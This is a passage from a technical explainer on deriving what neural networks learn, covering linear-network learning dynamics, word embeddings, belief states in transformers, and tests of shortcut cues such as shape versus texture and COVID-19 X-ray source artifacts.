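An *eigenvector* of this matrix is a pattern over the four items that the matrix only rescales, and the *eigenvalue* is the scaling factor. The pattern $(1,1,1,1)$, "living thing", has eigenvalue 7 because every row adds up to 7. The matrix turns $(1,1,-1,-1)$, animal against plant, into $(3,3,-3,-3)$, so its eigenvalue is 3. It leaves $(1,-1,0,0)$, canary against salmon, and $(0,0,1,-1)$, oak against rose, unchanged, so both have eigenvalue 1. The square roots of the eigenvalues are the table's *singular values*, 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1, which measure how much of the table each pattern accounts for.

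Saxe and colleagues proved that a network with small starting weights learns each pattern independently of the others. If $a$ is the strength of a pattern in the network and $s$ its singular value, then

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a),\qquad a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0},$$

where $a_0$ is the starting strength and $\tau$ a unit of time that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. The factor $a$ comes from having two layers, because each layer's weights change in proportion to the weights in the other. A weak pattern therefore grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at $s$. Learning it takes about $(\tau/s)\ln(s/a_0)$, which is inversely proportional to the singular value apart from the logarithm. With $a_0=0.001$, "living thing" reaches half its final strength at $1.49\tau$, animal against plant at $2.15\tau$, and the single species at $3.45\tau$.

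The staggered timing produces temporary errors that can also be calculated. In the finished network, three patterns contribute to the output "fly" for the salmon. "Living thing" adds 1/4, the distinction between animals and plants adds another 1/4, and the distinction between canary and salmon subtracts 1/2, so the total is zero. The network learns the last distinction latest, so the output for "a salmon can fly" climbs to about 0.38 at $2.6\tau$ before it falls back to zero. With smaller starting weights, the peak is closer to 0.5. A network stopped at the peak has an internal category for animals but hardly distinguishes fish from birds. In a network with a single set of weights, all the patterns grow in proportion, so the three contributions cancel throughout training. Saxe and colleagues compare the temporary error to young children's belief that worms have bones.

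The result depends on which properties are in the table. Without "move" and "have roots", the eigenvalues become 5, 1, 1 and 1. The network still learns every remaining property, but it never groups the canary with the salmon, because no remaining property separates that pair from the plants.

Some groupings are too weak to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues consider a category of $K_o$ items that tend to share $K_f$ properties, hidden among $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties. Members have each shared property with probability $p$, and everything else in the table has probability $q$. They define the category's coherence as

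$$C=\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}$$

and show that the network does not learn the category if $C$ is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties, $p=1$ and $q=0.5$, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it. With 35 of each, the coherence is 0.97 and the category stays lost in the noise. A narrow hidden layer has a similar effect. According to *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, a network with fewer hidden units than patterns learns only the strongest ones. With two hidden units, the network in the example would never tell a canary from a salmon.

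The proof assumes squared error, small starting weights, a small learning rate and uncorrelated inputs. Correlated inputs can speed up or slow down learning. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) found that a reweighted squared error makes a similar model learn all its patterns at the same time. The main evidence that the order carries over to nonlinear networks is an older simulation, which Saxe and colleagues compared with their own calculation. In that simulation, a multilayer nonlinear network trained on animals and plants also separated the two kingdoms first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual species.

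### Categories in word counts

Much the same mathematics applies to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words and are learned from real text. Word2vec, a method from 2013, learns embeddings by pulling together words that occur near each other and pushing apart words paired at random. Nobody gives it any categories, yet its embeddings support analogies by arithmetic. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

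Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, calculated what such a system learns. Let $P_{ij}$ be how often words $i$ and $j$ occur close together, and $P_iP_j$ how often they would do so if words were placed independently. The system's target is

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

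The entry of $M$ for a pair of words is 0 if the words are unrelated, 1 if they occur together three times as often as chance, and $-2$ if they never occur together. Karkada and colleagues replaced word2vec's loss with an approximation that is accurate when the weights are small, and weighted the word pairs so that errors on all of them count equally. Up to an additive constant, the loss is then proportional to $\lVert WW^{\top}-M\rVert^2$, where each row of $W$ is one word's embedding. An embedding has far fewer numbers than there are words, so $WW^{\top}$ cannot match $M$ exactly. The closest match reproduces only the eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues. From small starting weights, gradient descent learns these eigenvectors one after another, starting with the largest eigenvalue. The time to learn each one is again inversely proportional to its eigenvalue, apart from a logarithmic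 factor.

They tested this on two billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 numbers per word. The three strongest components in both word2vec and the simplified model corresponded to biography, government and geography. On a standard set of analogies, word2vec scored 68.0% and the simplified model 65.1%. Embeddings calculated directly from $M$, without training, scored 66.3%.

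An older calculation started from word2vec's exact optimum, the logarithm of $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$, and looked for the closest match that fits in 200 numbers per word. Those embeddings scored only 8.4%. The logarithm approaches minus infinity for pairs of words that almost never appear together, so those pairs dominate the fit. Gradient descent also doesn't get near that optimum in any realistic training time. The approximate loss gave a far better prediction than the exact one because it let Karkada and colleagues account for the embedding size and the learning rule from the start.

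The calculation has limits even for word embeddings. It requires a particular weighting of word pairs, which word2vec's usual settings approximate, and for arbitrary weightings nobody knows which solution training finds. It also gives each word one embedding, whereas word2vec normally learns two. A component can also be calculable without being meaningful. The words closest to the hundredth component were a jumble that included "il", "northern", "worker" and "oak". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) offers a reason why analogies work. If words differ in several independent attributes, and each attribute affects the surrounding words separately, then the strongest eigenvectors of $M$ make the arithmetic come out right.

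The counts can also predict a category's shape. Language models represent the months of the year as points on a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive this in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They observe that how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. Each row of $M$ for the months is then the row above shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such matrix are sines and cosines. The strongest pair gives month $m$ the coordinates $\cos(2\pi m/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi m/12)$, which lie on a circle. The predicted shapes matched both word embeddings and the internal representations of a large language model.

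When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, the months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate size. The time of year affects how often many other words occur, and those words are enough to put the months in order. Deleting the most direct evidence for a category from the training data may therefore not stop a system from learning it.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, with varying accuracy. In Bach's chorales, the assumption that chord statistics stay the same under transposition and inversion captures 82% of the structure in the counts. For stars and other celestial objects, the positions recovered from text had an average cosine of 0.55 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. The paper's idealised model predicts about this accuracy for a sample that small.

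### Tracking a hidden state

Counts of word pairs ignore word order, which a transformer can use. To derive what a transformer should represent, researchers train it on sequences from a *hidden Markov model*. This is a simple machine with a few hidden states that, at each step, emits a token and moves to a new state with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows the machine but sees only the tokens can at best hold a probability for each hidden state, and this list of probabilities is the *belief state*. After token $x$, the belief state $\eta$ becomes

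$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where entry $(i,j)$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that a machine in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

One such machine repeats three steps: it emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. Suppose an observer starts with no idea which step the machine is on. After seeing 0 then 1, the observer knows that the random bit comes next. After seeing 1 then 0, the observer should consider the 0 step and the 1 step equally likely to come next. In both cases, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the two belief states give different predictions for the token after that, which is certainly 0 in the first case and is 1 with probability 3/4 in the second.

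Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, proposed that transformers trained only to predict the next token would keep such belief states apart. They had a theorem for recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and must carry all they need in their current state. A transformer can look back at all earlier tokens at every step, so it could in principle work out a distinction only when it becomes relevant. Shai and colleagues therefore treat the claim about transformers as a hypothesis. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), which studies how the attention layers build up these representations, states that Shai and colleagues had shown that transformers must keep belief states apart, a stronger claim than the original paper makes.

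Their first test used a machine called Mess3, which has three hidden states. Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle, and Mess3's possible belief states form a fractal there. After training, the researchers fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations per token to the correct belief state, and the map's outputs reproduced the fractal. They still did when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the map sent everything to the middle of the triangle.

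A second machine, RRXOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the network's representations closely matched those between the correct belief states ($R^2=0.95$, where $R^2$ is the share of variation explained), but not those between next-token predictions ($R^2=0.31$). So the network represented distinctions that it did not need for predicting the next token. The full predicted pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers, so someone who examined only the last layer would have concluded that it was absent.

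Mess3 is weaker evidence than its fractal picture suggests, because its next-token probabilities have much the same geometry as its belief states. A network could reproduce the fractal just by representing its own output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested a much larger network, the ordinary pretrained language model Qwen3.5-9B, by giving it only tokens generated by hidden Markov models. Linear maps could recover the belief states from its activations, and they did so better than from the correct next-token probabilities for every hidden Markov model except Mess3.

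Later work has moved beyond single machines and artificial tokens. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained a transformer on two machines that influence each other, and a linear map recovered a separate belief state for each with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid a variable with eight states, arranged in a ring, in natural-looking text. The trained model tracked the variable, though more noisily than an ideal observer would. But a control model trained on the eight states just as often, without learning how one follows another, had an $R^2$ within about 0.08 of the trained model's. Most of that fit therefore came from recognising the current state from recent text rather than from knowledge of the sequence.

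The objective does not logically require linear representations. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts RRXOR perfectly but does not represent the belief states linearly. They also did not test whether the trained network uses the belief states to make its predictions. Their machines had three to five hidden states. The states behind ordinary language would far outnumber the activations in any model, so a language model could represent its belief states only in compressed form.

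The objective can also predict mistakes. McCoy and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that a language model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on a task such as decoding a simple cipher, where likelihood shouldn't matter. They found this pattern in the language models of the time. Bayes' rule explains why. Suppose the model's decoding favours the right answer over a wrong one by 4 to 1, before accounting for how common each is as text. The right answer then has a probability of 80% if both are equally common, but only $4/(4+100)$, or about 4%, if the wrong one is a hundred times more common. This kind of derivation needs no knowledge of the model's internals, but it predicts only which inputs will cause errors, not which representation is responsible.

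### When labels determine the representation

For classifiers, *identifiability theorems* give conditions under which training must recover the factors that generated the data. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove one for ordinary supervised classification. They assume that each input comes from a point $z$ on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and that the coordinates of $z$ are the underlying factors (size or position, for example). A continuous function maps different points to different inputs, such as images. Each class $c$ has a centre $v_c$, and its points scatter around that centre with a density proportional to $e^{\kappa\langle v_c,z\rangle}$, where $\langle v_c,z\rangle$ is larger the closer $z$ is to the centre and $\kappa$ sets how tightly the points cluster.

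The main steps are short. If the classes are equally common, the correct probability of class $c$ is proportional to $e^{\kappa\langle v_c,z\rangle}$. A classifier with representation $f$, class weights $w_c$ and scale $\beta$ outputs a probability proportional to $e^{\beta\langle w_c,f\rangle}$. At the minimum of cross-entropy these probabilities are equal, so the ratio between any two classes $a$ and $c$ must agree:

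$$\beta\,\langle w_c-w_a,\,f\rangle=\kappa\,\langle v_c-v_a,\,z\rangle.$$

If there are enough classes, pointing in enough different directions, these equations determine $f$ completely as a linear function of $z$. The representation therefore contains every factor, up to a linear change of coordinates. This undetermined change of coordinates corresponds to the matrix $A$ in the earlier example of two networks with identical outputs.

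The equations also show how many classes are needed to identify a given number of dimensions. A classifier for the twenty PASCAL categories could identify at most 19 dimensions this way, because twenty classes give at most 19 independent differences. A classifier that only separates "horse" from "not horse" could identify only one dimension.

In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, a linear map recovered the true factors with an $R^2$ of 99.8%. This fell to 82.1% with 20 factors and to 65.5% with very tight classes ($\kappa=50$), although both cases satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The drop for tight classes is probably because an input's exact position within its class hardly changes the odds of the label, so the loss gives gradient descent very little signal for learning that position. The theorem describes the lowest possible loss, which real training doesn't reach. Violating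 an assumption sometimes lowered the $R^2$ less. Scattering the points according to a normal distribution left it at 99.6%, while a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values, lowered it to 85.4%.

Tests on images match the theorem's conditions less closely. Reizinger and colleagues trained a network to name an object's category in computer-generated scenes, then predicted the object's size from the network's representation. The correlation with the true size was 0.99, compared with 0.21 for a prediction from raw pixels. Nobody knows the true factors behind ImageNet photographs, so they used properties that human annotators had marked. Linear classifiers could predict most of these from a trained network better than chance, but they could also predict a few, such as whether a picture is unusually dark, from an untrained one. The theorem doesn't cover factors that wrap around, such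 as an object's orientation, which may need a curved representation.

### Equally useful features, unequal representations

A deep linear network learns two patterns with the same singular value at the same speed, and they end up equally strong. This did not hold in experiments on nonlinear networks. Hermann and Lampinen, in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), trained image networks on data in which two features predicted the label equally well. The networks favoured one feature, usually the one that was easier to read from the network before training. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied networks that had learned to compute several features equally well. Simpler features and those learned earlier took up more of the representation.

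A small example shows why the linear theory misses this. Let two input bits take the values $+1$ and $-1$ at random, and let the label be their product. Each bit is uncorrelated with the label, so the singular value is zero and the theory predicts that the network will learn nothing. That is true of a linear network, but a nonlinear one can learn the product. Now add a third input that always equals the label. The product and the third input predict the label equally well, but the linear theory accounts only for the third input. A nonlinear network could use either, depending on how hard each is to compute, and a table of correlations doesn't include that information.

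A researcher who looks for the directions along which activations vary most will therefore find mainly the simple features. A more complicated feature may affect the output just as much but account for little of the variation. The two-cue classifier for shape and colour had a related problem, because a cue's numerical size determined its influence.

### Whether large models converge

If large models all learned the same representations, there would be no need to derive each model's categories separately. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even when they differ in design, training data or type of input. The evidence was that representations become more similar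 as models improve, including between image models and text models.

Researchers disagree most about how to measure similarity. Suppose two networks each represent the same 100 pictures with 100 or more numbers per picture. Even if all the numbers are random, a linear map can almost always turn one set into the other exactly, so a score based on linear fit will be perfect. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that greater width or depth can raise similarity scores in this spurious way. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffle which input in one model is paired with which input in the other, recompute the score each time, and measure how far the real score exceeds the shuffled ones.

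After this correction, most of the convergence in measures of overall geometry disappeared. For a given input, two models still tend to represent the same other inputs as the most similar, but the distances to those neighbours differ between the models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that even in the original study the link between performance and similarity held only for the nearest-neighbour measure. It adds that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging towards.

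The weaker claim looks sound and has some practical use. If one model treats a photograph of a zebra as close to photographs of horses, another capable model probably does too. But the two may draw the boundary of "horse" in different places or rely on different cues. Reizinger and colleagues also distinguish agreement among models from agreement with the factors that generated the data. Two models trained on the same flawed photographs could agree perfectly because both learned to use the same source tag.

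### What a derivation requires

Each derivation depends on facts that a practitioner may not have, and each fails in a recognisable way:

| What someone wants to derive | What they need to know | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Order of categories in a near-linear network | The table of items and properties, the loss, the size of the starting weights and the hidden layer | Categories appear in a different order, or all at once |
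| Components of word embeddings | Co-occurrence counts, the weighting of word pairs, the embedding size | Trained components do not line up with the calculated eigenvectors |
| Belief states in a sequence model | The process that generates the sequences | Next-token probabilities predict the belief states as well as the activations do |
| Factors behind a classifier's inputs | The factors and their distribution, enough varied classes, training close to the optimum | A linear map recovers the factors poorly on new data |

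Researchers still have to measure a trained system to check for any of these failures, but a derivation makes the measurements more informative because it gives researchers a specific prediction to test. A fractal in a network's activations would mean little if nobody had calculated it beforehand, because a search through enough projections of enough activations can turn up almost any shape.

Researchers can also choose the wrong properties for the data table without seeing any of these signs. A table for the PASCAL photographs would probably have had columns for manes, hooves and riders, but none for the source tag. A correct calculation from that table could then have given the wrong categories for a system trained on the photographs.

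## Testing which known cue a system follows

If the rival cues are known, a tester can find out which one a system follows without knowing its training objective or looking at its weights. The tester builds inputs on which the cues point to different answers, or inputs that lack one of the cues, and counts the system's responses. The hard part is making good test inputs, and a long dispute about image classifiers shows how much the result can depend on them.

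### From a list of cues to a score

Suppose a classifier has labels for twenty kinds of animal, and a tester suspects that it tells cows from camels by the ground they stand on. The tester starts by counting how often the two cues agree in the training pictures. Here are some invented counts:

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 480 | 20 |
| Camel | 15 | 485 |

The ground alone gives the right answer for 965 of the 1,000 pictures, so a classifier that gets 99% of them right must also use something else. In the other 35 pictures the ground and the animal disagree, so the data already contains a small conflict test. Suppose a classifier makes 20 errors, all of them cows on sand labelled "camel" or camels on grass labelled "cow". Its accuracy is 98%, but it follows the ground in 20 of the 35 conflict pictures, or 57%.

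Some cues are hard to measure by eye, so *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one named cue, such as the sharpness of an image, and runs them on collections of chest X-rays. If a detector's output separates patients with COVID-19 from patients without it, the cue predicts the label in that collection. Sharpness and contrast both predicted the label in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. These results show which cues a system could use, but finding out whether it does use them requires testing the system itself.

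Thirty-five pictures are too few for a precise answer, so the tester makes more, for instance by pasting cows onto sand and camels onto grass. Of $n$ such pictures, let $n_A$ be the number of answers that follow cue $A$ and $n_B$ the number that follow cue $B$. Two numbers summarise the result:

$$r_A=\frac{n_A}{n_A+n_B},\qquad c=\frac{n_A+n_B}{n}.$$

The reliance score $r_A$ is the share of answers that follow $A$ among those that follow either cue, and $c$ is the share of pictures on which the system follows either cue at all. Here are invented counts for two classifiers, with 200 conflict pictures each:

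| | Follows animal | Follows ground | Some other label | Reliance on ground | Follows either cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier P | 60 | 100 | 40 | 62.5% | 80% |
| Classifier Q | 6 | 10 | 184 | 62.5% | 8% |

P and Q have the same reliance score, but Q recognises hardly anything in these pictures. Q's score is also based on only 16 answers, so its 95% margin of error is about 24 percentage points, compared with P's 7.5. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to ratio scores for this reason in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They add that a ratio can rise because a system has become worse at using the other cue.

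A cue-removal test needs a different score. The share of performance that the system retains is $(a'-g)/(a-g)$, where $a$ is accuracy on the original inputs, $a'$ is accuracy without the cue, and $g$ is the accuracy of guessing. A classifier with twenty equally common labels that falls from 95% to 77% when the ground is plain grey retains $(77-5)/(95-5)=80\%$. Subtracting $g$ matters most when there are few labels. With two labels, a classifier that falls from 95% to 50% does no better than guessing, although the plain ratio of the accuracies is 53%.

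Conflict tests and removal tests can give different results for the same system. The earlier linear classifier with weights $(0.1,0.3)$ follows colour whenever shape and colour conflict. But on the training input $(1,3)$, its score is 0.1 without colour and 0.9 without shape. Both scores are positive, so the answer stays correct, and a removal test that checks only the answers, not the scores, finds no reliance on either cue. The results differ because a conflict test measures which cue the system follows when both are present, while a removal test measures whether it can do without a cue. When two cues are redundant, the system can often answer correctly with only one of them.

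Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, score a system using pairs of inputs that differ in one cue and agree in the other. For each kind of pair, they take the share in which the system gives both inputs the same answer and subtract the share in which the same answer would be right. Suppose a two-label classifier gives the same answer in 30 of 100 pairs that differ only in the ground. The right answer is the same for both inputs in all of these pairs, so the result is $0.30-1=-0.70$. The classifier also gives the same answer in 80 of 100 pairs that differ only in the animal, where the right answers always differ, so the result is $0.80-0=0.80$. The *shortcut bias* is half the difference between the two results, or 0.75. In this example, it would be 0 for a classifier that always follows the animal and 1 for one that always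 follows the ground. In their experiment on coloured digits, the network learned colour early in training and the digit became dominant only later, so any such score applies to the point in training when it was measured.

### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant to test whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, recognise objects by shape or by texture. Many researchers had assumed that CNNs build up from edges to parts to whole shapes.

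The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures. The animal textures were skin or fur, while the textures for categories such as "bottle" were pictures of many bottles side by side. All four networks in the study recognised every one of these pictures. The researchers then used *style transfer*, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 test images, five for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category. They left the 80 images in which the two categories were the same out of the analysis.

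Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons, having been told that there was no right or wrong answer. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

In a second experiment, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its share of shape answers was 81%, compared with 22% after training on the ordinary pictures. The network's design therefore doesn't force it to follow texture. Ordinary ImageNet pictures allow it to, because local detail is nearly enough to label them. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses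 for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When a network of the same design was trained and tested on the repainted pictures, the figure was only 10.0%.

### The same question with one cue removed

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that the "texture" in the test images also included colour and pieces of outline. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage in a network that pools evidence from the whole picture. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have steered their choices towards shape.

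Geirhos and colleagues ran two control experiments that bear on these objections. In the first, they told people to ignore shape and report the texture. People still mostly reported shape, so the neutral wording of the original instructions can't explain the human result, though these people answered using the same icons. In the second, they filled the object's silhouette with the texture and left the background white, and the networks' bias towards texture was weaker. That supports the complaint about the background, although such images also lack the contours inside an object.

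Burgert and colleagues removed cues instead of setting them against each other. They cut 800 photographs into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, or used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape such as an ear or a wheel. To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges. To remove colour, they converted the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took part, and they chose from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals:

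| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The fine shuffle hurt the basic ResNet-50 far more than smoothing did, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on local shape. Modern training, which alters the training pictures in more varied ways, greatly reduced this reliance in the same architecture. The CLIP model, which learned to match pictures with captions, came closest to people.

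The columns are not strictly comparable, because the alterations were not equally strong. By the paper's measurements, a bilateral filter of nearly the same strength as the one used in the comparison left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the fine shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have reduced the network's performance more. Shuffling also creates straight edges that no training picture contains, and some modern training methods cut or mask patches, so networks trained that way may have been exposed to similar alterations. The paper acknowledges both problems and notes that suppression only reduces a cue.

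Comparing people with the basic ResNet-50 within one column avoids the problem of unequal strength. With smoothing, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the network lost 20%, so even in this test the network depended on texture much more than people did. But the test does refute the simple claim that people use shape and networks use texture. One network lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when small pieces were shuffled, which would not have happened if networks made little use of shape.

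Much of the disagreement comes from the design of the two tests. A network can classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant and still recognise an ordinary cat with smoothed fur. The linear classifier likewise followed colour when the cues conflicted but didn't need it. The categories also differ, since Geirhos and colleagues count a picture full of bottles as a texture, while Burgert and colleagues would count anything in it that identifies a bottle as local shape. Both results fit a network that relies on small details, including both surface patterns and short contours, and gives the overall arrangement less weight than people do.

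The cue a CNN relies on also depends on what it is trained to classify, so reliance on texture or shape is not a fixed property of CNNs. When Burgert and colleagues applied the same alterations to ResNet-50 networks trained on other kinds of images, networks for medical images were the most sensitive to loss of colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images were the most sensitive to loss of texture.

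Kim and colleagues criticise both tests. Many of the original conflict images are hard to recognise, but this is easy to miss because the usual analysis considers only a few of the network's 1,000 labels. If a network's top guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", dropping "rabbit" from the list changes the answer to "cat". With all labels allowed, CNNs named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. With the restricted list, they named the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. People agreed with one another fairly well about the shapes but poorly about the textures.

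The replacement test shows the network shape and texture in separate pictures and scores how highly it ranks the right label. For example, right labels ranked first, second and tenth score 1, 1/2 and 1/10, for an average of 0.53. This measures sensitivity to each cue without a ratio. However, the test uses ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as clocks, and ten others with distinctive textures, such as brain coral. A network that is better at recognising clocks than corals would seem more sensitive to shape. The test also doesn't show which cue the network would follow if the two conflicted.

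### Chest X-rays from two sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Several groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another, so anything that differed between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals.

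One of DeGrave and colleagues' two data sets combined 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital with 408 positive images that a public repository had collected from scientific articles and websites. The other came from hospitals in the region of Valencia in Spain. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. On new images from the sources used in training, the networks scored 0.992 for one data set and 0.995 for the other. On images from the data set not used in training, they scored 0.76 and 0.70. The networks therefore lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing.

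A drop like this shows that something failed to carry over, but not which cue was responsible. DeGrave and colleagues first tested some other explanations. The drop also occurred with simpler networks, and in tests that counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it. The second result makes it less likely that the drop came from the two data sets using labels that meant different things. Heatmaps highlighted the patient's shoulders, the edges of the image and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers then edited the images to test whether the networks relied on these features, as had been done with the source tag on the horse photographs.

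Researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. In the negative image, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. In the positive image it fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so other cues were still enough for a confident diagnosis. To check whether any edit of this size would have the same effect, they also swapped 1,000 random patches. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only about four raised the negative image's score by more. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised its estimated probability from about 0.001% to 0.8%.

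Testing on outside data can also miss a proxy, because the proxy may be present there too. The difference in patient position appeared in both data sets, so it may account for part of the performance on outside images. DeGrave and colleagues estimate that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease, but they didn't measure each cue's contribution. The published version covered hundreds of models, and Janizek told Physics World that changing the data had a large effect while changing the architecture had little.

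### Traces of the camera and the file format

A tester can list side markers after looking at a few X-rays, but some cues are invisible. Cameras, image software and JPEG compression all leave small patterns in the pixels, and the JPEG pattern depends on the quality setting. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied whether and why vision encoders pick up these patterns. Vision encoders are networks that turn pictures into representations for other systems to use.

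The first test used a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict the compression settings or the camera from the encoder's activations. This shows whether the representation contains the trace. The second was a conflict test, in which each test picture received the label of the training pictures with the most similar representations. In one version, training pictures of the right class had the same compression as the test picture and all others had a different compression. The other version reversed this. If compression had no influence on similarity, accuracy would be the same in both versions.

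Networks trained on ImageNet failed the conflict test to varying degrees, and probes could identify the traces far better than chance. The suspected reason is that pictures of different subjects tend to be made with different cameras and software. For example, in a large collection of captioned pictures from the web, photographs of football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. In ImageNet, the link between label and compression is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V). It is 0.067 in a larger version of ImageNet, and networks trained on that version were more sensitive. But the two versions differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence for the suspected reason.

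An experiment with controlled compression is more convincing. Stojnić and colleagues defined 22 combinations of compression settings, assigned one to each class, and recompressed the ImageNet training pictures. In some training sets a picture's class always determined its compression, in others only part of the time, and in one the compression was random. With random compression, a probe could barely predict the settings from the trained network's activations. As the link between class and compression became stronger, the probe did better, the gap in the conflict test grew, and accuracy on ordinary pictures eventually fell. Accuracy rose on test pictures with the same link, as expected if the network uses the compression trace to name the object.

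The networks also became more sensitive to resizing, camera make and aperture, although the experiment hadn't tied any of these to the labels. They seem to have learned to represent fine pixel patterns in general, so the useful category for a tester is probably broader than "JPEG quality". Blurring, recolouring and converting some training pictures to greyscale reduced the sensitivity considerably. But the sensitivity can be useful, because the same patterns help to tell generated images from photographs.

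### Irrelevant details in physics problems

The same kind of test works on text if the tester can be sure that an edit leaves the right answer unchanged. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, ensure this with physics problems that a computer algebra program can solve. One problem gives an object's mass and speed, mentions the floor area of the laboratory, and asks for the object's kinetic energy. The program shows that floor area doesn't appear in the formula for the answer. Four versions of the problem differ only in the floor area.

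The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered all four correctly, but the probability it gave to the right answer was about 64% lower with the largest floor area than with the smallest. Mishra and colleagues called a model sensitive to a problem if this probability fell by at least 39% (a drop of 0.5 in its natural logarithm) in any of the three altered versions. By that standard, Qwen was sensitive to 70 of 140 problems and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 32. Both models were sensitive to 25 of the problems. The largest effects came from irrelevant numbers close to the answer, such as a torque of 6.9 beside a correct torque of 6.928.

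Counting only right and wrong answers would have missed the effect of the floor area. But taking the largest of three drops raises the score whenever a model's confidence fluctuates, whatever the cause. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the percentages don't apply to current systems.

### The coin at the end of the level

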